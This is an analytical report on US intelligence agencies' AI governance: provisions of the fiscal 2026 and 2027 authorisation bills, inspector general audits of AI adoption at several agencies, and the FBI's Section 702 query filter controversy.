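The general duty to test AI remains. The NSA's director and the DNI had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which the government may publish "where appropriate". If it does, outside specialists could judge the quality of the tests without seeing the results.

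Below the presidential level, the DNI can set binding rules for all the agencies through an intelligence community directive. Avril Haines, Biden's DNI, appears to have issued one on AI, Directive 505, as she left office in January 2025. In March 2026 the DNI's office was drafting a new AI policy framework. Trump's memorandum mentions neither document, but it requires the heads of intelligence agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line once the new guidance is out, and to review them every year. The directive and the draft would both have to change if they conflicted with it.

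### Performance tracking and public models in the fiscal 2026 act

The AI sections of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law on 18 December 2025, survived the June rescission because a president cannot rescind a statute by memorandum. That year's intelligence authorisation act is one division of the defence law.

Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The agency can share this guidance with companies and researchers. The section sets no requirements for the agencies' own use of AI that overseers could check.

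Section 6602 contains the duty that matters most to an auditor. The head of every intelligence agency must "track and evaluate performance" of the AI that the agency buys or builds, including its efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The duty covers all AI, so an agency cannot avoid it by deciding that a system is not high-impact, and it cannot be waived. However, the section sets no deadline, does not define the eight qualities, requires no particular method and does not make agencies report the results to Congress or anyone else. With these gaps, an agency could probably comply by surveying satisfied users once a year.

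The two intelligence committees tried to supply some of the missing detail in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. They thought agencies should at least:

- document where a system's data came from, as far as that information is readily available;
- keep testing the system, including in real-world conditions;
- set conditions for retraining it or taking it out of use;
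- monitor, after a purchase, whether it achieves what the agency bought it for.

An inspector general could use this list as an audit plan with few changes. Elsewhere in the statement the committees "direct" agencies to act, but here they only give their view of what tracking should include. They use similarly mild language about training data, saying that agencies should try to evaluate it before adopting a system and should avoid, where practicable, public models that contain information about Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully.

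Section 6602 also gives each agency's AI lead the title of chief AI officer and encourages agencies to share models and code. The intelligence community's chief information officer has until 18 December 2026 to identify systems that several agencies could use. Sharing would save money but also spread any fault in a model to every agency that adopted it, and an inspector confined to one agency might see only a small part of the problem. The chief information officer must also offer agencies template contract terms on data rights, which could help auditors if agencies use them to obtain a vendor's records.

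Section 6603 requires the DNI to apply the community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to commercial models that agencies install on classified networks. A model that anyone can buy can behave quite differently once an agency connects it to secret files and asks it about people. Without this section, an agency might still have argued, though weakly, that rules for developing AI did not cover commercial products. But the DNI decides what is possible, and the section does not require anyone to report where the policies don't apply.

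The section also requires standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as translation and recognising objects. Agencies are to have a secure place to test a model before they buy it. Congress assigned the standards to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the DNI, but set no deadline. It also specified that nothing in the section authorises officials to make a vendor alter a model to favour a viewpoint.

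Congress was stricter about measuring adoption. Section 6621 gave six agencies, including the CIA, NSA and NGA, 270 days to develop metrics for how successfully they adopt new technologies and what difference the technologies make. They must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees by 18 December 2026. This entitles the committees to aggregate information on how quickly agencies are adopting AI, but not to the performance record of any one system.

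The NSA and NGA are part of the Defense Department, so they may also have to follow rules for the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new departmental team that will set standards for testing, securing and assessing AI models. The CIA is outside the department, so it and the NSA could test the same model under different rules.

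### The fiscal 2027 bills

The Senate intelligence committee approved a bill for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026, and the House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. The legislation can create duties for agencies only if both chambers pass the same text, usually as part of the defence bill in December, and the president signs it.

The Senate bill would do much more for oversight than the 2026 act. Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the DNI to report to both intelligence committees every 180 days on "novel" uses of AI that any agency was considering for the coming year. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory, broke a restriction in that inventory, or was high-impact under executive branch policy. Each report would describe the risks, the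 tests done and still needed, and whether the agencies had the money for them.

This would reverse the usual order, in which Congress hears about a system after an agency has come to depend on it. The first part of the definition matters most, because it doesn't depend on whether an agency admits that a use is high-impact. An agency could still avoid telling Congress about a new tool before using it, either by describing an inventory entry so broadly that the tool seemed to be already listed, or by conceiving the tool and starting to use it between two reports. The reports would be classified, and the requirement would expire in October 2032.

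Section 703 covers AI agents, which it defines as systems that choose a series of actions and can carry them out directly on data or computer networks, excluding systems that only advise a person. Within a year, the DNI would have to review whether the agencies' access controls can handle agents, including whether officials can trace each of an agent's actions to the cleared person it acted for. Until then, the DNI could not let departments outside the intelligence community use the community's information in their agents.

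After the review, the DNI would issue policy on agents. The bill lists detailed safeguards, including logs of an agent's inputs and actions and ways to reverse unauthorised actions, but the DNI would only have to "consider" them. Section 703 would also have agencies track AI incidents, which it defines as breaches of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition would clearly cover an agent hijacked by a hacker, but probably not one that confidently misidentified someone while working as designed.

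The bill also covers labelling, but more narrowly than the 2024 framework did. Section 706 would require a lasting label on AI output that could help choose targets for lethal strikes. The label would name the model, the task and someone who could answer questions. Section 703 would only require officials to study whether to identify AI-generated material in other intelligence. Section 702 would require the DNI to review how agencies use AI in lethal targeting and to report how autonomous the tools are and whether a person must check their output before it circulates.

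The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) includes a dissent by Ron Wyden, who calls the bill "a dramatic retreat" from oversight. Among other things, he objects that the general counsels of the CIA and the DNI's office would no longer need Senate confirmation. These lawyers advise on whether secret activities are legal, and would presumably advise on whether a use of AI is unlawful surveillance. Wyden does not criticise the bill's AI sections.

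The House bill would write the post of intelligence community chief AI officer into law, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Haines had appointed one, but the post has no basis in statute, and it is unclear whether anyone holds it now. The 2026 act still makes this officer responsible for writing the testing standards. If the post is empty and the DNI has not chosen a substitute, nobody is responsible for writing them. The House bill would also increase spending on access to the most advanced models and widen the powers of the IC IG.

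### One tool under the old rules and the new ones

Suppose an agency builds software that uses travel records, intercepted messages and location data from a broker to score people. Each morning it gives analysts a list of the 200 people with the highest scores, including some Americans. An analyst who finds a score convincing can nominate that person for a watchlist, which may stop the person from boarding a plane.

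Under the 2024 framework, the agency's lawyers would first have asked whether the tool tracked people "solely" because of protected activity. If attendance at a protest was one of forty factors in the score, they could probably have approved it. Deciding whether the tool was high-impact would have been harder. It resembles the listed example of classifying someone as a threat, but the agency could have argued that the software only sets the order in which analysts read files, and that the analysts do the classifying. In making that argument, the agency would have ignored the people with low scores, whose files nobody reads, and the likelihood that an analyst will trust a high score.

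| Stage | Under the 2024 framework | Under the rules of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use prohibited? | The agency checks nine prohibitions. **Nobody outside learns of it.** | The agency checks the general ban on unlawful surveillance. **Nobody outside learns of it.** |
| Is it high-impact? | The agency decides. If the answer is no, the remaining safeguards do not apply. **Nobody outside learns of it.** | The June memorandum has no such category; the new governance policy may restore it. **Nobody outside learns of it under the published rules.** |
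| Does it work? | The agency tests it, and staff who did not develop it evaluate it. **Nobody outside learns of it.** | The agency must track its performance under the 2026 act. **Nobody outside learns of it.** |
| Can the agency skip a safeguard? | The chief AI officer can waive one in writing. **The White House learns of it through the annual list.** | The performance duty has no waiver; other waivers depend on the new policy. **No published rule requires notice.** |
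| Does the tool go on a list? | It goes on the annual high-impact list. **The national security adviser learns of it.** | It should go in the agency's own inventory. **No published rule sends the entry to Congress.** |

Even under the old rules, the first outsider to hear about the tool would have worked for the president. That official could have questioned it, but would not have had the independence of a judge or an opposition senator. The loss of the framework removed this one certain notice but did not affect notice to Congress, because the framework had never provided a route for it.

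The intelligence committees, an inspector general or the FISA court might still learn of the tool through their general powers, which did not change in June 2026. If the Senate bill became law, the committees should receive a description of the tool before the agency used it, because it would be new to the inventory. The people with the highest scores would never learn of it.

### Speed, competition and waivers

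Trump's memorandum argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built AI for their militaries and spies with little regard for civil liberties. Such arguments in Washington are usually mainly about China. The administration also wants to close the gap between the models the public can buy and those intelligence officers can use at work. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up adoption and protect AI systems from foreign theft.

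The concern about delay is reasonable. If a review takes nine months, analysts may receive a model that is already out of date, and until then they work with older tools that also make mistakes. An overloaded analyst who never reaches an important message has also failed. But the published memorandum gives no example of a safeguard that delayed a useful system. NGA Maven and the CIA's AI projects were both running on a large scale while the 2024 framework was in force, though the agencies might have moved faster without it.

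The administration also denies abandoning restraint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as more cautious than the administration's early enthusiasm for deregulation. That reading seems right for the security of the models, where the June orders add duties, but the caution is harder to see in the rules on how agencies may use AI on people.

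The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, focuses on that second question. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights "lip service." Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush exposes Americans to harm, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

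Civil liberties groups had also been dissatisfied with the 2024 rules, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that they left national security agencies to police themselves. Each agency decided whether a use was high-impact, picked the evaluators and granted its own waivers. A chief AI officer works for an agency head who may badly want the system. One ground for a waiver also favoured the systems that most needed scrutiny, because the more an agency relies on a tool, the easier it is to claim that pausing to test it would impede critical operations.

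Agencies need some kind of waiver. During a hostage crisis, officers may have to use a translation model that nobody has finished testing in the language they need. An outside body that had to approve each exception would need people on call with the right clearances and technical knowledge. A waiver at least leaves a dated document with a reason and a name, which an inspector general can later compare with what happened.

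An agency that decides a tool is not high-impact may leave no such document, and it avoids all the minimum practices at once rather than one at a time. Civilian agencies have also reclassified systems with little explanation, but researchers could spot this in the published inventories. To spot it at an intelligence agency, someone with a clearance would have to compare two years of secret lists and would also need a list of the systems the agency had decided to leave off.

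## 2019 to 2026: what inspectors general found when they audited AI

Finding the AI systems an agency has left off its list requires comparing the list with the agency's own records. Inspectors general have the access to do this, but in May 2019 Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, warned that they might not have the resources. He wrote to Congress that the government planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but that he saw little sign that overseeing it was a high priority. He thought the imbalance "could lead to an accountability deficit".

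Nathan Strout of C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported that Atkinson acknowledged the promises to protect privacy and civil liberties in a presidential order and the DNI's new strategy, but considered them too general and asked for a more concrete and transparent plan. His office made AI oversight one of its five programme objectives, invited specialists to speak to the other agencies' inspectors general, and briefed the DNI and the oversight committees. That November he told Congress that inspectors general faced "mounting" difficulties in finding, sorting and analysing large amounts of data, and that he had chosen AI as a subject for review, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019).

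Inspecting the NSA's AI took longer. Inside Defense reported that an evaluation announced in August 2020 ended without a result in July 2021, and that the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department began a joint one the next month. They finished in October 2022. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is classified, but the office has put a copy, presumably redacted, in its freedom of information reading room.

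The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) contains a short public summary of an evaluation of whether the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence in line with Pentagon and intelligence community guidance. The evaluators found that the NSA had made a start but needed a better inventory of its AI tools and clearer requirements for documenting them. Without a full inventory, auditors can miss a tool, as the NSA's oversight staff once missed a database of phone records.

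### What Congress told the auditors to look for

In December 2022 Congress gave every inspector general responsible for an intelligence agency two years to audit its work on AI. Section 6721 of the fiscal 2023 act set three questions:

- How well was the agency developing, buying and adopting AI to improve intelligence "in a timely manner", and did it follow the DNI's policies and ethical principles?
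- Had the agency carried out each provision of the act's title on emerging technology?
- What administrative or technical barriers stood in the way of "accelerated adoption"?

Two of the three questions were largely about speed. Most of the title concerns procurement, including prototype contracts, training for purchasing staff, access to secure rooms for small contractors, and tools for building AI without writing code. Auditors who checked compliance with it were therefore mostly checking whether the agency had made AI easier to buy. But auditors could also use the first question to justify testing systems, because the DNI's guidance covers accurate, reliable and ethical use.

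The inspectors general coordinated their audits through a working group that met monthly and wrote a standard framework. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the group disbanded in October 2024 after completing audits "at each IC element". However, Treasury's inspector general did not publish its audit until April 2025, more than three months after the legal deadline.

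The framework did not produce comparable scores. Energy's auditors counted 13 relevant requirements in the title, Justice's counted 15, and Treasury's counted 23. Each team left out provisions it thought did not apply, and the teams divided the rest differently. A score of one out of 13 at Energy is therefore not clearly worse than three out of 15 at the FBI.

### Energy: one requirement met out of 13

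The Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence protects nuclear and other scientific secrets and analyses foreign technology. Auditors examined the office from February to October 2024, using audit steps supplied by the IC IG. They interviewed headquarters staff and read documents. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) reports that the office had met one of the 13 requirements, by appointing a chief AI officer.

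The office was directly responsible for only one of the other 12, a report to Congress on its AI work that was due by June 2023 and that it had not sent. The DNI had to act first on the remaining 11, and staff at Energy had mostly heard nothing. An appendix lists one of the 11 as complete because the DNI had delegated a special contracting power in February 2024. After the fieldwork ended, an official told the auditors that the DNI had begun circulating a draft AI policy.

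The office was already using AI tools from other agencies and planning some of its own. It had no AI policy and was not writing one. Its chief information officer had no experience introducing AI and intended to rely on traditional controls such as configuration management, which tracks changes to a computer system. Those controls can show that somebody installed a new version of a model, but not whether it makes more mistakes than the old one.

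The auditors recommended that the office finish the overdue report, keep seeking money and staff for AI, and train its officials. Management agreed to all three and promised the report by the end of February 2025.

The audit excluded AI that other intelligence agencies pay the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop, so it may have missed some of the most advanced work. If a laboratory built a model for the NSA, the NSA's inspector general, not Energy's, would have had to examine how the laboratory developed it.

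### Justice: the FBI's ethics queue and the DEA's single tool

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the most detailed of the public reports. It covers the whole FBI and the small intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The auditors interviewed officials and reviewed policies and the agencies' answers to the DNI's questionnaires. They found that 10 of the 15 provisions depended on action by the DNI's office. Of the other five, the DEA had completed four and the FBI three. As of September 2024, neither agency had sent Congress its report, which was 15 months late.

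The FBI set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021. A team that wants to move an AI project beyond research and development must describe the project's purpose, risks and monitoring to the council, which then votes. If the team cannot show that it meets the requirements, it must revise its plan or give up the project. From January 2022 to July 2024 the council approved 20 uses, taking an average of 40 days for each. Another 17 were still waiting in July 2024, after an average of 173 days, and one of them had waited 302 days.

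The queue grew because the FBI paused most ethical reviews in 2024 to prepare for stricter ones, as it adjusted to new White House rules and waited for Biden's national security memorandum. It planned to resume reviews in January 2025. The auditors called the changing rules a barrier to AI adoption, but the rules also hindered oversight.

An FBI official told the auditors that AI on national security systems was originally exempt from the council's review, even though the council was supposed to apply the DNI's ethical principles for intelligence work. The FBI ended the exemption because it expected the memorandum to require it to do so. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, and it is unclear whether the FBI still sends those systems to the council.

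FBI staff also said that vendors may build AI into ordinary software without telling the buyer, a problem no internal policy can solve. The FBI can be certain whether a product contains AI only if the vendor supplies a "software bill of materials", a list of the product's components, and few vendors do. Employees could therefore be using AI that the council has never reviewed and that is missing from the inventory. The FBI was compiling its first inventory of all its AI during the audit. It began in March 2024 by asking which systems used computer vision, asked about all other AI in August, and sent system owners a detailed questionnaire in November.

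The DEA's intelligence office had one AI tool, which sorted and summarised foreign public reporting on drugs. Another intelligence agency had built and vetted it. The auditors were more concerned about how little AI the office used than about this tool. Its staff read thousands of investigative reports a month and wrote about 800 intelligence products without automation. They had no backlog, but the auditors thought AI could free them for other work and recommended a study of the office's needs.

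The auditors recommended that both agencies assess their AI needs and send their overdue reports to Congress, and that the FBI delegate the special contracting power or explain why it could not. None of this would require anyone to check whether an AI tool gave correct answers. Both agencies agreed to all five recommendations, according to the inspector general's press release, *DOJ OIG Releases Report on DEA's and FBI's Efforts* (2024).

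The auditors tried to address the ethical question in the statute, but the FBI's AI policy was still a draft during their review, so they could not fully evaluate whether the FBI's efforts matched the DNI's principles. They also did not comprehensively review the ethics council's process. A fuller review could have established whether any of the 17 waiting projects were already running.

### Treasury: an audit of AI at an office that had none

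The Treasury Department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) studies financial intelligence, such as how terrorist groups and sanctioned states move money. The department's Office of Inspector General reported in *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) that OIA had no AI capabilities. Staff blamed a lack of money above all, followed by missing guidance from the DNI, a shortage of trained people and old computer systems.

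The office was responsible for seven of the 23 provisions and had implemented three, two of them late. Three others depended on guidelines that the DNI had not issued, and the office had overlooked the seventh. The office sent its report to Congress 33 days late because two officials had each expected the other to write it. The acting chief information officer said he learned on the day the report was due that he was responsible for all of it. The office was 402 days late in naming an official to handle security approvals for certain computer systems.

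The auditors recommended a written procedure that assigns responsibility for legal requirements, which is sensible advice but has little to do with AI. Management agreed and expected to have the procedure in place by the end of March 2025.

The Treasury report acknowledges that its evidence was mainly testimony. When officials said they had done something, the auditors checked emails and minutes. When staff said the DNI had not consulted them on 14 of the 16 provisions that required consultation or coordination, the auditors could not confirm this and accepted the staff's account. Relying on testimony mattered little in this audit, but auditors who judged a working model that way would learn mainly what its operators believed about it.

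### The DNI's office and the NSA

All three departmental audits found provisions that an agency could not carry out until the DNI's office acted. The IC IG, that office's own auditor, finished examining it in December 2024. The IC IG reported publicly only that the DNI's office was developing and acquiring AI, faced some barriers, had coordinated with other agencies and was still implementing the law. The IC IG made no recommendations because the work was making progress. Further details are in a classified annex.

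Four months earlier, IC IG officials had confirmed to the Justice Department's auditors that the DNI's office had not acted on nine provisions, several of which were due in 2023. The draft policy that Energy's staff heard about suggests real progress, and the IC IG credits the audit with policy updates and better compliance. But inspectors general track recommendations until an agency carries them out, and without a recommendation, the IC IG had no formal item to follow up if progress stopped.

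The NSA's inspector general also completed the required audit. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists the three statutory questions and reports in one sentence that the NSA's AI governance was still evolving and that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI. The agency agreed to the recommendations, which the public version does not describe. However, recommendations can stay open for years. At the end of March 2025, the NSA had 228 open recommendations on all subjects, the oldest from 2011.

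The IC IG's statement about audits at each agency implies that inspectors general also examined the CIA, NGA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites), and the intelligence offices at the State Department and Homeland Security. The working group's public summary gives no findings for any of them, only the general finding that the audits showed how much the agencies' AI work depended on the DNI's office.

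### Context: AI governance across the Pentagon

Auditors found similar delays in the Defense Department, which includes four of the largest intelligence agencies, among them the NSA and NGA. Their findings concern the department as a whole rather than its intelligence work specifically.

In November 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, was overdue in producing a departmental AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. Without these documents, other parts of the department did not know exactly what the office was responsible for, or where its job ended and the chief information officer's began. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspector general urged the office to publish the plan, sort through the existing AI guidance and approve a policy.

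The Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts. A team that small would struggle to check whether a department with millions of personnel is carrying out required tests and reviews.

### Auditing paperwork and testing systems

An auditor can check whether an agency has a policy, a responsible official and an inventory, but an agency could have all three and still use a model that is often wrong. An auditor can also examine a system in use to find out whether it is accurate, whether the agency is using it lawfully, and whether staff use it properly.

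| Audit | What the auditors examined | Did they test a working system? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, joint evaluation (2022) | Inventory and documentation of AI tools, compared with official guidance | The public summary mentions no test |
| Energy (December 2024) | 13 legal requirements, officials, funding and training | No |
| FBI and DEA (December 2024) | 15 legal requirements, policies, the ethics council and the inventory | No |
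| DNI's office (December 2024) | Legal requirements, adoption, barriers and coordination | The public summary mentions no test |
| NSA, statutory audit (by March 2025) | Legal requirements, adoption, barriers and governance | The public summary mentions no test |
| Treasury (April 2025) | 23 legal requirements, funding, staff and computer systems | No; the office had no AI |

No public account of these audits describes a test of a system's accuracy, lawfulness or proper use. The classified NSA reports might contain one, but nothing in their published objectives and findings suggests it. The closest thing in the reports is an arrangement the FBI itself made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to test the accuracy of certain facial recognition tools. The auditors only noted that this arrangement existed.

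The DEA's tool would have been a good one to test first, but the auditors instead recorded that another agency had vetted it. An auditor could have collected a month of the foreign articles the tool processed, asked a drugs specialist to read a sample of those it ranked as unimportant, and counted how many mattered. The specialist could also have compared the tool's summaries with the originals. The test would have exposed few secrets because the articles are public. To check whether analysts used the tool properly, the auditor could have asked them to show how often they opened an article before relying on its summary.

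The auditors had reasons to begin with paperwork. Congress had asked them about legal provisions and barriers, and they had to answer by a fixed date. Auditors also have trouble choosing a fair sample of systems before an agency has listed them all, and in 2024 the FBI had not. Treasury had nothing to test. An inventory or a named official gives the next auditor somewhere to start.

These reasons are weaker now. The FBI doubled its number of AI applications in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The Justice Department's public inventory for that year has 315 entries, 188 of them in active use, and the department acknowledges it has withheld others.

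Past failures also suggest that audits of paperwork miss a lot. In 2008 the NSA's phone-records programme had court orders, legal approvals and regular written reports, so an auditor with a checklist would probably have passed it. Dutch inspectors found gaps in their services' access logs by searching the systems themselves.

Testing takes specialists and time, and the IC IG, which had issued the 2019 warning, had neither to spare. In March 2025 it reported that it had missed deadlines on several tasks set by Congress and had delayed or deferred all of its discretionary work to clear the backlog. Agencies were adding AI tools while their overseers could examine only what the law required them to, a situation that resembled the deficit Atkinson had described.

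The audits may still have influenced the law. The IC IG briefed the staff of both intelligence committees on its findings and says the briefing informed congressional action on AI. That action was probably the AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which include a duty to track how well each system performs. If agencies keep those records properly, an inspector general could repeat some of the measurements to check whether the results match. But the 2023 act required only one round of audits, and the new duty does not add another.

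## 2024 to 2026: searches of Americans' messages that no audit counted

Inspectors general audited the agencies' AI work once, mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff. Congress has demanded much closer checks on the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702. Since April 2024, the Justice Department has had to review every search that the FBI identifies as being about an American. Four months after Congress passed that requirement, the department's lawyers learned that a menu in an FBI system let analysts pull up an American's messages without recording a search, which bypassed all the new checks. The menu was an ordinary filter, like those in email programs and online shops, and no public account describes it as AI.

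### Why searches have their own rules

Agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also store messages that those targets exchanged with Americans. When an analyst searches this data for an American's name, phone number or email address, the search is a "U.S. person" query. Critics call it a backdoor search because the government would need an individual court order to intercept the same American's messages directly.

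The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that such a query usually reflects an interest in a particular American who "necessarily was not a target" of the collection. The query therefore intrudes on that person's privacy a second time. Judges disagree about how much this matters under the Constitution. The FISA court asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable and does not test each query separately. A federal court in New York has ruled that querying stored Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment search, as Nextgov's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reports.

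Under the procedures the FISA court approves, an analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design it to retrieve little else. An analyst who knows that a foreign hacker has been writing to an administrator at an American hospital could probably search for the administrator's address, but not for the names of everyone who works there.

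The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center all hold Section 702 messages that nobody has screened for Americans' information. The FBI receives only material connected to its own national security investigations, which covered about 3% of targets in 2025. Its queries have still caused most of the controversy, partly because the FBI also investigates Americans for ordinary crimes.

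### 278,000 improper searches and the 2024 law

From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers noticed a rise in FBI queries that broke the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) attributes many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the query standard. The FBI's software made the errors worse because staff could run a long list of names as one "batch job", so one bad choice of search settings could produce many improper queries. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

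The FBI changed its systems and training in 2019, but the violations continued. Between 2020 and early 2022 its staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. In one case they searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

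In 2021 and 2022 the FBI introduced stricter controls, including prior approval for politically sensitive searches. Its systems also began to leave out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. Recorded queries about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023.

Congress put several of these controls into law on 20 April 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act and the court-approved procedures based on it set these rules for FBI queries about Americans:

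- Before the search, the analyst writes down the facts that justify it.
- A supervisor or an FBI attorney approves it in advance, except in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury.
- The Justice Department audits it within 180 days.
- The FBI may not search only for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.
- If the search concerns a member of Congress, the FBI must promptly tell congressional leaders and the member.

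The FBI initially let only attorneys approve the queries, and the inspector general noted that compliance improved afterwards. The FBI's own audit office also reviewed every query about an American, so each one was checked once beforehand and twice afterwards, a level of scrutiny few intelligence activities receive.

The law required the Justice Department to audit the queries that the FBI itself identified as being about Americans, so a mislabelled query could escape the full audit. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 queries identified as being about Americans for the latest quarter, and another 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not being about an American. Reviewers could at least find these mistakes, because each query had left a record.

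### How the filter worked

The filter was part of an FBI system whose name the government blacked out in the court's 2025 opinion. An analyst first used a drop-down menu or search bar to choose an FBI case number, or an account or phone number under surveillance, and could then review the messages sent to and from the target.

The software also listed the "participants", the people who had communicated with the target. In the drop-down version, it showed how often each appeared in the results. When the analyst selected a participant, the system displayed that person's communications. If the participant was an American, the analyst was reading messages chosen because they belonged to that person.

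If the analyst had typed the same American's email address into the ordinary search page, the law would have required a written reason, an attorney's approval, a record and an audit. Selecting the address from a list triggered none of these. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog that summarised the privacy board's account of the tool, officials originally treated this step as a way to sort material the analyst had already found, not as a separate query.

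That view has some merit. The analyst could lawfully have scrolled through all the target's messages and read only those from one American, without running a query. People who filter a spreadsheet by name do not usually consider that a new search.

The Justice Department rejected this view after examining what the software did. When an analyst selected a participant, the system searched the raw Section 702 data using that participant's account as the search term, rather than rearranging the results of an earlier query. As with the NSA's alert list 15 years earlier, lawyers had to understand the software before they could see that the rules applied to it.

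The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The FISA court mentioned it in a footnote to an opinion that September and ordered further reports. The department gave the court its conclusion on 7 February 2025, about six months after learning of the tool. By 10 March the FBI had switched the filter off and promised to notify the court before using it again. On 18 March the court approved the programme for another year.

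Nobody has published a count of the searches analysts ran this way. The Justice Department told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches met the legal standard, and that it was still asking the FBI what records existed. Most of the searches may have been justified, since everyone on the list had been in contact with a target. An auditor who started with the messages analysts had opened, rather than with the list of queries, might have noticed that some of those messages did not match any query on the list.

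### The secret opinion of March 2026

The FISA court ruled on the subject again on 17 March 2026. Its opinion is still classified, so the public knows of it only through journalists, senators and a summary that the administration sent to Congress. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) describes a ruling about filters that agencies used to narrow Section 702 results without formally searching for a person. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026) cites a WIRED report that these filters let analysts extract Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The court nevertheless approved another year of collection.

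The Brennan Center, citing the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, says that after the FBI shut down the first filter, it used a second one, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. If so, government lawyers allowed a tool much like the one they had just judged to be running queries. The second filter may have worked differently enough to justify their decision, but only the opinion or a description of the software would show whether it did.

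The court told the agencies to re-engineer their filters to comply with the rules on queries, according to administration talking points that the *Times* obtained and The American Prospect (2026) quoted. In *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms* (2026), a speech to the Senate on 16 April, Ron Wyden cited press reports that the administration was appealing to avoid fixing the problems. The outcome of the appeal is unclear. Wyden has also warned of a secret legal interpretation of Section 702, which concerns a different classified opinion, though some reporters have confused the two.

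On 30 April the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee asked the DNI and the acting attorney general to publish the March opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter, which said that senators needed the opinion to debate the law's renewal. The administration missed that date and then the legal deadline of 13 September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Significant FISA court opinions must go through a declassification review and become public within 180 days. The government had released the 2025 opinion, with redactions, two days before its deadline.

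In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to conceal misconduct. On 24 November EPIC sued the DNI's office for the opinion under the freedom of information law. Patel hoped agencies could disclose more about their AI partly because earlier FISA court opinions had been published, but the executive branch controls whether and when such opinions are published.

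### Two readings of the same figures

By the government's figures, the 2024 reforms worked. The FISA court reported in 2025 that the Justice Department had audited 4,732 FBI queries about Americans under the new law, of which 31 (0.66%) failed the legal standard. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports 98.9% compliance.

The Justice Department's inspector general interviewed 26 people, read many internal documents, and concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be running widespread improper searches. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. The inspector general based this conclusion on the department's oversight reports and a single year of searches, and declined to predict that the improvement would last.

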